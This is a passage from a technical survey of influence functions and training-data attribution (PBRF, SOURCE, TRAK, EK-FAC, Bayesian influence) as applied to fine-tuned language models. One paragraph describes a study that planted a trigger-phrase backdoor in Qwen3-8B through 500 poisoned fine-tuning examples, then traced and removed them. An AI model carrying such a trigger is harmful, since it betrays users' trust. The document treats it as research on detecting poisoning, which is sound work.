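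In image classifiers trained on MNIST, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.95 in a network with 2,600 weights to 0.24 in the larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.46, and three other networks had higher correlations without weight decay than with it.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that large, so much of the change they measured after removing an image may have come from the extra training.

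### Five steps from retraining to the influence formula

Bae and colleagues go from leave-one-out retraining to the usual formula in five steps and measure how much each step changes the result.

The first step changes where retraining starts. Leave-one-out retraining normally starts from the original weights, which for fine-tuning are the pre-trained ones. The influence formula describes the neighbourhood of the trained weights, so it is closer to a warm start, which continues training from those weights. The two methods can reach different weights when the data do not determine every weight. Suppose a model outputs $a x_1 + b x_2$ and trains from $a = b = 0$ on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a target of 1. It reaches $a = b = 1$. If the second example is removed, retraining from the original weights gives $b = 0$, while a warm start leaves $b$ at 1 because the model already fits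 the remaining example.

The single-number model from the background section, fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, illustrates the other four steps. Its loss is half the squared error, averaged over the four values. The optimum is still 4, but training now starts at 6 and stops early at 5. We then remove the 10 from the data.

- **Proximity:** Without damping, further training takes $w$ to 2. With damping of 0.75, $w$ stops at 3.5.
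- **Non-convergence:** Further training would have lowered $w$ from 5 to 4 even with the 10 still in the data. Bae and colleagues remove this effect by replacing the training loss with one that is already at its minimum when $w = 5$.
- **Linearisation:** The formula uses the gradient and curvature at 5 and treats the removal of the 10 as a very small change.
- **Solver:** An iterative method approximates the product with the inverse matrix and stops before it has fully converged.

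| Calculation | Result | Change from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from 6 to convergence | 2.00 | −3.00 |
| Continue from 5 (warm start) | 2.00 | −3.00 |
| Add damping | 3.50 | −1.50 |
| Remove the effect of longer training | 4.17 | −0.83 |
| Linearise | 4.29 | −0.71 |
| Stop a simple solver after five steps | 4.33 | −0.67 |

The warm start has no effect here because the loss has only one minimum. The final estimate is less than a quarter of the change produced by retraining, and damping and early stopping cause nearly all of the difference. Linearisation and the solver together account for only 0.16.

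### The proximal Bregman response function

The fourth row of the table is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\hat w$ be the weights at which training stopped. The PBRF is the set of weights that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(x_i; w), f(x_i; \hat w)\big) + \epsilon L(z, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - \hat w\|^2,$$

with $\epsilon = -1/n$ for removing example $z$.

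The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds its tangent at the old output:

$$D_i(y, \hat y) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(\hat y) - \nabla \ell_i(\hat y) \cdot (y - \hat y).$$

For half the squared error, this is $\frac{1}{2}(y - \hat y)^2$, so the model's own predictions replace the training targets. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predicted probabilities from the old ones. Both are zero at $\hat w$ and never negative, so $\hat w$ is optimal until $\epsilon$ changes, even if training stopped early.

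The second term cancels the loss on $z$, so the model can fit that example less well. The third is the damping penalty. Together, the three terms describe a model that partly unlearns $z$ while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were.

### How large the five parts are

Bae and colleagues measured the parts in models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer Transformer language model trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each part as the average distance between the outputs before and after the corresponding step. The table gives five of their results, including one for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers.

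| Model and dataset | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

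For most of the networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at most a tenth the size of the other parts. The Transformer was an exception, with a linearisation error about a sixth of its proximity gap. This exception matters here because the Transformer was the only language model in the study.

A small distance could still be a large relative error if the PBRF itself hardly changed the outputs. The correlations rule this out for most of the networks. Across five networks trained on MNIST, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 with the changes under the PBRF. Their correlation with the changes after retraining from the original weights ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. These low correlations are imprecise because they come from only 20 deletions per network, but they are clearly lower than the correlations with the PBRF. For LeNet, a small image classifier,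 the rank correlation between the estimates and the PBRF was only 0.52.

Some of this agreement is built in, because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF to include the damping and early stopping that affect the estimates. Their experiments also show that the remaining approximations do little harm when only one example is removed. The linearisation error rose sharply when they removed larger shares of the data. If forty bad examples together strengthened a concept direction, the sum of their separate estimates could therefore be less accurate than any one of them.

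Bae and colleagues also tested how much early stopping matters by continuing training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and taking the difference. On four datasets, this raised the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured effect of removing the example from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Tests of influence estimates on a fine-tuned model should include such a control, since fine-tuning often stops well before convergence. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) names uncertain convergence during fine-tuning as one reason for the poor results it reports.

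### The linear approximation inside the formula

Bae and colleagues used the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. For a network with one output and half the squared error as its loss, the Hessian of the loss on one example is

$$\nabla_w f\, \nabla_w f^\top + (f - y)\, \nabla_w^2 f.$$

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second is the curvature of the network multiplied by its error. A linearised model has no curvature in its weights, so the second term is zero and the Gauss-Newton matrix is its exact Hessian.

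In the two-weight network $f(x) = v \cdot u \cdot x$, with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, the output on the pair (1, 3) is too low by 1. The Gauss-Newton matrix and the full Hessian are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix would be equal if the network fitted the pair exactly. If the target were 7 instead of 3, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian would be −3, and the loss would curve downwards in some direction. The Gauss-Newton matrix would stay the same. It can never have negative curvature, but it can have zero curvature, as it does here, so it still needs damping.

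For other losses that are convex in the output, such as cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton matrix is $J^\top A J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs and $A$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to them. This matrix equals the linearised model's Hessian at $\hat w$, but the two can differ at other parameter values because $A$ changes with the outputs. To make them equal everywhere, one also has to replace the loss with its quadratic approximation.

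If we make both replacements and also replace the loss on $z$ with its tangent, the PBRF has a closed-form solution, which is the damped influence formula with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This influence estimate is therefore exact for a model linearised at the trained weights, much as LQF's solution is exact for a model linearised at the pre-trained weights.

### Linearising before or after fine-tuning

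A linearisation at the pre-trained weights can predict the whole change from fine-tuning and divide it among the training examples, but only if the network stays close to linear over the entire distance the weights move. This condition did not hold for many of the language tasks in Malladi and colleagues' study.

A linearisation at the fine-tuned weights predicts how the finished model would respond to a small further change in the data. The prediction requires the network to be close to linear only over the short distance that this change would move the weights. This is why Bae and colleagues could find almost no linearisation error in networks whose training may have been very nonlinear.

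Both can miss an effect on a hidden state. Suppose the two-weight network starts fine-tuning with $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, and its only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 0.9375. Gradient descent in small steps takes it to $u = 1.25$ and $v = 0.75$, where it fits the example exactly. The hidden state at $x = 1$ is $u$, so the example raised it by 0.25.

The linearisation at the pre-trained weights misses the rise because $v$ starts at 0 (see the section on LQF). The influence function at the fine-tuned weights also gives zero, because the example no longer has any error. The PBRF is zero for the same reason, so a more accurate solver would not help. Comparing the hidden state before and after fine-tuning gives the correct 0.25, but only because there is a single example.

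### Whether the PBRF is a useful counterfactual

People who trace behaviour to data usually want to know what would have happened if an example had been absent from training. Grosse and colleagues introduce influence functions with a similar question about adding a sequence to the training set. The PBRF instead describes how a model that has already learned from the example would change if it had to fit that example less well. If an example caused a lasting change early in training, the PBRF may not reflect that change at all.

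Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not require the exact result of retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images, then ranked the images by how much removing each one would change the loss on that same image. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found more than 80% of the wrong labels. This shows that the PBRF can be useful, but the only baseline was random checking, and sorting the images by their loss might have worked about as well.

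Leave-one-out retraining is itself a poor standard for judging influence estimates when the effect of one example is smaller than the noise in training. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the procedures that earlier work had used to validate the estimates. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that every attribution method they tested agreed much less well with retraining when they removed one example than when they removed a large group.

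Removing groups of training data and retraining can therefore test whether a ranking is useful, whatever the estimates represent in theory. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this by training 270 versions of a language model with 67 million weights, with different groups of data removed. According to the paper, this validation does not show that the scores predict the size of the effect, and the scores may miss redundant sentences that matter only as a group.

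The objection is harder to dismiss for hidden states, because fine-tuning changes them as the weights move from $w_0$ to $\hat w$, and the PBRF starts from $\hat w$. The PBRF can help to find examples that still support a concept direction in the fine-tuned model, but it cannot measure how much each example contributed to the change in hidden states.

### Separating pre-training from fine-tuning

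The influence formula does not include the pre-trained weights. If two fine-tuning runs on the same data ended at the same weights, each example would get the same score in both, even if one run had moved the hidden states far and the other hardly at all. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that influence functions also give identical examples the same score wherever they occur in training. A sentence in both the pre-training and fine-tuning data would get the same score for both appearances.

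Combining the two datasets does not solve the problem, because the formula then assumes that the final weights are optimal for all the data, but fine-tuning often makes a model worse on what it learned earlier.

Unrolling avoids this by differentiating through the training steps themselves. With one example per step, removing example $z$ from step $t$ changes the final weights by approximately

$$\eta\, (I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{t+1})\, \nabla_w L(z, w_t),$$

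where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $k$. The gradient comes from the moment when the model trained on the example, so it can be large even if the final model fits the example perfectly. Each later step then shrinks the effect in directions of high curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, fifty further steps leave 0.5% of the effect where the curvature is 1, and 95% where it is 0.01.

Wang and colleagues used this approach on Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Data from a brief period at the start had a large influence on the final model. Influence then stayed low for a long time before rising gradually towards the end. Their formula also shows that later examples on the same subject reduce an earlier example's effect. A method that uses only the final weights could not have found this pattern.

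Exact unrolling needs the weights from every step, which is too much to store for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues reduce the cost by dividing training into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. They estimate both from a few saved checkpoints and call the method SOURCE. For a fine-tuning segment with $n$ examples, $K$ steps and learning rate $\eta$, removing an example changes the weights by about

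$$\frac{1}{n} F(\bar H)\, \bar g, \qquad F(\sigma) = \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar g$ is the example's average gradient and $\bar H$ is the average Hessian. The function $F$ applies to each eigenvalue $\sigma$ of $\bar H$, which is the curvature in one direction.

Where the curvature $\sigma$ is high, $F(\sigma)$ is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the undamped influence formula. Where it is low, $F(\sigma)$ is close to $\eta K$, because training ends before the weights can move far. A damped inverse, $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$, behaves similarly if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and $K = 100$ steps, this gives damping of 0.1. Damping can therefore represent the limited length of training as well as fix numerical problems.

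In the example with four numbers, training from 6 to 5 in small steps corresponds to $\eta K = 0.69$. The SOURCE formula predicts that removing the 10 would lower the result by 0.57. Retraining from 6 without the 10, for the same number of passes over the data, gives 4.38, a drop of 0.62. The prediction is close because the formula accounts for when training stopped.

For an example from pre-training, SOURCE computes the effect at the end of pre-training in the same way, then multiplies it by $e^{-\eta K \bar H}$, with $\eta$, $K$ and $\bar H$ taken from fine-tuning. This factor is the share of the effect that remains in each direction after fine-tuning. Multiplying either weight change by the Jacobian of a hidden state would give the effect on that hidden state. Bae, Lin and colleagues also extend the derivation to optimisers such as Adam.

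SOURCE was tested on models with up to 120 million weights by removing random subsets of the data and retraining. It gave better predictions than influence functions on models trained for only three epochs. It also did better at tracing the behaviour of image classifiers trained on two datasets in turn back to the first dataset. This is equivalent to tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its pre-training data, so it does not directly test attribution to fine-tuning data. The tests also measured outputs, not hidden states. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions that use the same curvature approximation.

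### Choosing the counterfactual first

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument beyond the PBRF. An influence score depends on the behaviour being measured, the change made to the data and the training process that turns this change into a new model. Two methods that differ in any of these can rank examples differently even if both are exact.

They demonstrated this with logistic regression on FashionMNIST, where they could compute the effects almost exactly. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings by effect on a logit and by effect on the loss had a $\tau$ of 0.41. Rankings from one gradient step and from full re-optimisation, which the inverse Hessian describes, had a $\tau$ of 0.04. Logistic regression is linear in its weights, so the network's curvature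 cannot explain this disagreement. The neural tangent kernel describes a single gradient step, so its rankings may have little in common with those of an influence function even where both approximations hold.

Li and colleagues then fixed all three choices and measured the approximation error alone. The rankings became less accurate as the gradient step or the change in an example's weight grew. The ranking for a logit stayed accurate because a logit in this model is a linear function of the model's weights.

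The choice of behaviour also mattered when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model, on 5,000 science questions. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. Four gradient-based methods were good at finding the examples with wrong answers when the measured behaviour was the logit of the answer or its margin over the other choices, with average precision between 0.64 and 0.94. Average precision fell to 0.11–0.13, little better than chance, when the measured behaviour was the loss on the explanation. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations.

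In another test, 500 examples taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, had an average precision of 0.87 with the answer logit and 0.48 with the loss on the whole response. Retraining without the top 10% of examples in the answer-logit ranking cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%, about the same as removing all 500 harmful examples. This is strong evidence that the selected examples caused the behaviour.

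To apply this framework to hidden states, we must first choose an input, a layer and a direction to project onto. To find out which fine-tuning examples moved that projection, we should ask how it would change if we removed an example or group and fine-tuned again from the pre-trained weights. A damped influence function can use the same projection, but it replaces the new run with a small adjustment to the finished model. Unrolling is closer to the intended process because it follows the training path from the pre-trained weights.

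## Computing influence in large models with TRAK and EK-FAC

The influence formula requires multiplying by the inverse of a matrix with a row for every weight. TRAK and EK-FAC both make this computation feasible. TRAK compresses each example's gradient to a few thousand numbers, which makes the matrix small. EK-FAC keeps the gradients at full length but builds the matrix for each layer from two much smaller ones. Both linearise the network around its trained weights, so their scores estimate how the finished model would respond to a change in its data.

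### TRAK: a regression on compressed gradients

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) treats a trained network as a logistic regression whose input features are the network's own gradients. For a classifier, the output it linearises is the margin $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, then equals $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, the logistic regression loss. A first-order Taylor expansion around the trained weights $\hat w$ makes $f$ linear in the weights, and each example $z_i$ has the gradient $g_i = \nabla_w f(z_i; \hat w)$ as its input features.

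This regression has as many features as the network has weights, so the second step compresses each gradient by multiplying it by the same random matrix $P$, which gives a short vector $\phi_i = P^\top g_i$. Apart from a constant factor, the inner product of two short vectors is close to that of the original gradients. With 4,000 random columns, the typical error is about 1.6% of the product of the gradients' lengths. For mT5-small, a language model with 300 million weights, compression to 4,000 numbers reduces the matrix from $9 \times 10^{16}$ entries to 16 million. The random matrix would have over a trillion entries, so the software generates them as needed instead of storing them.

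The third step scores each training example $z_i$ by its effect on the output for a test example $z$:

$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^\top \Big(\sum_j \phi_j \phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1} \phi_i\, (1 - p_i).$$

This is close to the plain influence estimate from the section on LQF, with $1 - p_i$ as the remaining error on the training example. Park and colleagues left out the leverage correction because it had little effect on their results.

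TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a random half of the data. Averaging reduces the noise from random seeds, which no score for a training example can explain. Using random halves also helps with duplicates, because if a dataset contains a sentence twice, about half of the models will have trained on exactly one copy. About half of the models will not have trained on a given example, so the average of $1 - p_i$ stays well above zero even if every model that trains on the example memorises it. This may partly make up for the missing leverage correction.

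The last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. It helped only on the image tasks with more than two classes.

To apply TRAK to a hidden state, one would replace $\phi(z)$ with the compressed gradient of the state's projection onto some direction and keep the rest of the formula unchanged. The averaging step then requires the direction to have the same meaning in every model. This is plausible for several fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained weights, but not for models trained from scratch, because their hidden units have no common order.

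### Testing TRAK by retraining

Park and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the results of retraining. They drew 100 random halves of each training set, trained five models on each half and averaged the models' outputs. They predicted the output for each half by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over test examples. The table gives this score, with the number of trained models each method used in brackets. The datamodels method, which needs the most compute, fits its scores directly to the results of thousands of retraining runs.

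| Model and dataset | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to influence functions, which covered only the last layer here because the solver diverged or ran out of memory when more layers were included. TRAK's main advantage over datamodels is that it needs less compute. On QNLI, TRAK took 640 minutes on one graphics processor, while the datamodels took about four months of processor time. With enough retraining runs, datamodels become more accurate than TRAK.

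The QNLI result is the most relevant because it comes from fine-tuning. BERT is a language model of about 110 million weights, and QNLI is one of the five tasks on which Malladi and colleagues found no kernel behaviour. Linearising around the fine-tuned weights can evidently give useful predictions on tasks where linearising around the pre-trained weights might not. But the two studies used different models and training methods. Park and colleagues also made their test easier by removing the last nonlinearity before BERT's output layer, and they used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW.

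Training ten models to explain one is inconvenient, but checkpoints from a single run can replace some of the separately trained models. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for models from 100 separate runs.

Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on mT5-small, fine-tuned on encyclopaedia abstracts, by looking for the abstracts responsible for each fact the model had learned from fine-tuning. BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model, was much better than TRAK at finding abstracts that state the fact. But when they retrained the model without the abstracts that TRAK scored highest, accuracy on the facts fell by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and 12% for the abstracts labelled as stating the fact. A model may learn a fact from text that does not state it. For example, it might learn from a sentence about Bulgarians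 that a person from Korea is a Korean.

Park and colleagues also applied TRAK to the representations of CLIP models, which map images and captions to vectors in a shared space. They used it to find the training pairs that bring a particular image and its caption together. When they retrained without the 400 highest-scoring pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, the normalised similarity between the two vectors fell by 0.36. It fell by only 0.11 when they instead removed the 400 pairs closest to the image and caption in the shared space. The training examples whose representations are most similar to a test example's are therefore not necessarily the ones that influenced it most.

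### EK-FAC: inverting one layer at a time

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC. Like K-FAC, which LQF uses to speed up training, it ignores interactions between layers and handles each weight matrix separately. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4.2 million weights, so its block of the Gauss-Newton matrix has $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ entries. Storing the block would take about 70 terabytes, and inverting it would take roughly $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

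The block has a structure that makes a shortcut possible. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is $s a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector of inputs to the layer and $s$ is the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC therefore approximates the block with two matrices: $A$, the average of $a a^\top$, and $S$, the average of $s s^\top$. The first has 1 million entries and the second 17 million. Inverting both takes about $7 \times 10^{10}$ operations, a billion times fewer than inverting the full block. If $V$ is the gradient of the measured quantity, arranged as a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, its product with the inverse is

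$$S^{-1} V A^{-1}.$$

The large block never has to exist.

Damping complicates this, because adding a constant to the diagonal of the block destroys the factored form. EK-FAC avoids the problem by working in the eigenbasis, the set of directions along which the approximate curvature acts independently. Let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ be the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. The computation has three steps:

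1. Rotate the gradient into the eigenbasis: $\tilde V = Q_S^\top V Q_A$.
2. Divide each entry $\tilde V_{ij}$ by $\Lambda_{ij} + \lambda$, where $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the curvature in that direction and $\lambda$ is the damping.
3. Rotate the result back by multiplying by $Q_S$ on the left and $Q_A^\top$ on the right.

EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues $\Lambda_{ij}$. K-FAC computes each one by multiplying an eigenvalue of $A$ by one of $S$, which is right only if the inputs and the output gradients vary independently. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and $a$ and $s$ are both 2 for half of the tokens and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature, the average of $a^2 s^2$, is 8. K-FAC averages $a^2$ and $s^2$ separately and multiplies the results, giving $2 \times 2 = 4$. If $s$ were 2 only when $a$ was 0, the true curvature would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 4. EK-FAC instead measures the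 average squared gradient along each eigenvector direction, which gives the right answer in both cases. In a larger layer it is still approximate, because the eigenvectors come from K-FAC.

The correction also helps with text, where a layer's gradient is a sum over the tokens in a sequence. If the gradients of 512 tokens point the same way, the curvature is 512 times what it would be if they were unrelated. Grosse and colleagues compute $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were unrelated, then measure $\Lambda$ using gradients summed over whole sequences.

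For the example layer, the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ take up 5.25 times as much memory as the weights. For the largest models, Grosse and colleagues had to split the matrices within each layer into smaller blocks. A LoRA matrix with 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs has only 32,768 weights. Its EK-FAC matrices are 513 times as large, but they still contain only 17 million numbers.

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as a standard iterative solver did, and it needed only a small fraction of the computation when there were several measured quantities. Both agreed with the PBRF better than the plain inner product of gradients, which uses no curvature matrix. The researchers then studied models of up to 52 billion weights, more than sixty times larger than the largest one on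 which they had checked the accuracy.

### Scoring the training examples

Once the matrices are ready, each measured quantity requires one product with the inverse. A training example's score is the inner product of that result with the example's gradient. For pre-training data, computing these gradients is the bottleneck, because scoring the whole dataset takes about as much compute as pre-training the model.

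Grosse and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the test text. This takes little compute, but it misses training text that is related in meaning but worded differently. The second was to compute each training gradient once and use it for many test texts. That requires keeping all the test gradients in memory, so they stored each one as a rank-32 matrix. In the example layer, this takes 164,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million, with negligible loss of accuracy. In most of their experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences, a small part of the pre-training data.

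Fine-tuning data rarely needs either remedy. Scoring five thousand examples takes about as much computation as one pass over them, so the search can cover every example, including those that share no words with the query.

The scores also help show whether a few examples or many are responsible for a behaviour. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the test text. Influence was concentrated, but Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of an output copied from particular training text, except for famous quotations. These results are for pre-training, and could be quite different for a small fine-tuning set with a few unusual examples.

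### Splitting influence by layer and token

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, an influence score is a sum of separate contributions from each layer. A training sequence's gradient is also a sum over its tokens, so the score splits further:

$$I_M(z) \approx -\sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \nabla_\ell M^\top (G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\ell L_t(z).$$

Here $G_\ell$ is the approximate curvature of layer $\ell$, and $\nabla_\ell L_t(z)$ is token $t$'s contribution to the training gradient for that layer.

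For the 52-billion-weight model, Grosse and colleagues averaged the layer contributions over the top 500 sequences for each of 50 test texts. On average, influence was spread almost evenly through the network, but individual texts had clearer patterns. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and memorised quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. When the researchers ranked sequences by the middle layers alone, the top results more often shared a theme with the test text. For a sentence on how people measure inflation, ranking by the upper or lower layers favoured passages containing the phrase "consumer price index", while ranking by the middle layers favoured a general discussion of economic indicators.

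The layer split has two limitations. It covers only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, because Grosse and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed. Ignoring interactions between layers can also distort it. In the two-weight LQF example, the exact solution moved $(u, v)$ by (0.05, 0.025), but setting the off-diagonal entries of the curvature matrix to zero gives (0.057, 0.05). This raises the estimated change in the output at $x = 1$ from 0.125 to 0.164, and the second layer's share of that change from 20% to 30%.

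The token split is harder to interpret. A token's contribution depends on earlier tokens, which affect the layer's inputs, and on later tokens, which affect the gradient at the layer's outputs. If a model gathers information about a sentence at the full stop, the full stop may get a high score even though deleting it would change little. Grosse and colleagues use the split to find the influential part of a long passage and draw almost no conclusions from the sign of a single token's score. They also found that sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant to the test text.

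The layer split shows which weights carry the influence on the output, not where the model's representations changed. For example, the network $f(x) = c \cdot b \cdot a \cdot x$ has hidden states $ax$ and $bax$. The table shows the first-order effects at $x = 1$ of three changes that a training example might cause when all three weights start at 1.

| Change in weights | Influence on output by layer | First hidden state | Second hidden state |
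|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ rises by 0.1 | 0, 0, +0.1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| $a$ rises by 0.1 | +0.1, 0, 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| $a$ rises by 0.1, $b$ falls by 0.1 | +0.1, −0.1, 0 | +0.1 | unchanged |

In the first row, the third layer accounts for all the influence and neither hidden state changes. In the second row, the first layer accounts for all the influence and both hidden states change. In the third row, the total influence on the output is zero even though the first hidden state changes.

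Finding where a representation changed requires measuring influence on the hidden state itself. Weights above the chosen layer then have zero gradient, and splitting the influence among the weights below shows which of them moved the hidden state.

### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pre-training data

A fine-tuned model's behaviour may depend on something it learned in pre-training. The ordinary influence formula does not distinguish the two stages. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends EK-FAC to trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour back to its pre-training data.

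They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$, the same kind of penalty as in LQF. A pre-training example first shifts the pre-trained weights $w_0$, and the penalty passes part of this shift on to the fine-tuned weights $\hat w$. Apart from a constant factor, the influence of example $z$ is

$$-\nabla_w M(\hat w)^\top (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z, w_0),$$

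where $H_{\text{pt}}$ and $H_{\text{ft}}$ are the Hessians of the pre-training loss at $w_0$ and of the fine-tuning loss at $\hat w$. EK-FAC approximates both inverses. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $\sigma$, the share of the shift that survives is $\alpha/(\sigma + \alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001, a curvature of 0.01 leaves 1% of the shift and a curvature of 0.000001 leaves 99%.

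Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Bao and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that fine-tuned weights stay close to the pre-trained ones. In two pairs of public models, the distance between them was at most 8% of the length of the pre-trained weight vector. The penalty would therefore have added little to the loss, but the weights may still differ from those that training with the penalty would have produced, since they might be close to $w_0$ only because training was short.

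To check the accuracy of EK-FAC, Bao and colleagues compared it with a slow iterative solver on a language model in which they analysed about 1.6 million weights. The rank correlation with the solver's results was 0.61 for EK-FAC, 0.22 for the plain inner product of gradients and 0.01 for TRAK. After 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds for each test text, while the solver took 15 minutes. TRAK's low correlation is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because the solver applied the influence formula to one model, while TRAK averages over several models and is designed to predict the effect of retraining.

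The two-stage formula was tested on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights. The task was to retrieve sentences that state the facts in the model's answers. With light damping, the two-stage formula did better than the ordinary formula and keyword search, although retrieval was far from perfect. The test involved no retraining, so it is weak evidence about what caused the answers. The mT5 experiment showed that sentences stating a fact may not be the ones that taught it. A case study with dolly-v2-3b, a model of about 3 billion weights, illustrates the difference between stating an answer and influencing it. The model answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but the most influential Wikipedia article explained that they are not a Chinese tradition and that people in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the 19th century.

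### Sampling instead of inverting

The Bayesian influence function, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, needs no inverse at all. It replaces the single set of trained weights with a cloud of nearby weights, in which settings with a lower loss are more likely. Formally, the probability of $w$ is proportional to $e^{-T\bar L(w)}$, where $\bar L$ is the average training loss and $T$ sets how tightly the cloud gathers around the minimum. Adding a little more weight to example $z$ shifts the cloud, and the average of the measured quantity changes at the rate

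$$-T\, \text{Cov}\big(M(w), L(z, w)\big).$$

If $M$ tends to be high wherever the loss on $z$ is low, training more on $z$ will raise $M$.

For a quadratic loss, the cloud is a normal distribution with covariance $(TH)^{-1}$. If $M$ and the loss on $z$ are also close to linear across the cloud, the formula reduces to the ordinary influence function. For the single number fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the cloud has mean 4 and variance $1/T$, and the covariance between $w$ and half the squared error on the 10 is $-6/T$. Multiplying by $-T$ gives a rate of 6, so the estimated effect of removing the 10, one of four values, is to lower the fitted number by $6/4 = 1.5$, as before. When a network's loss is not quadratic, the samples also reflect curvature that a second-order expansion leaves out. A penalty on distance from the trained weights keeps the cloud local and acts as damping.

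In practice, one takes noisy gradient steps around the trained weights and records the loss on every training example at each sampled point. This suits hidden states because one only has to record a projection, not differentiate it. The drawback is sampling noise. With 400 independent samples, an estimated correlation has a typical error of 0.05, and the true correlation for most of five thousand fine-tuning examples could easily be smaller than that.

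### Tests on fine-tuned language models

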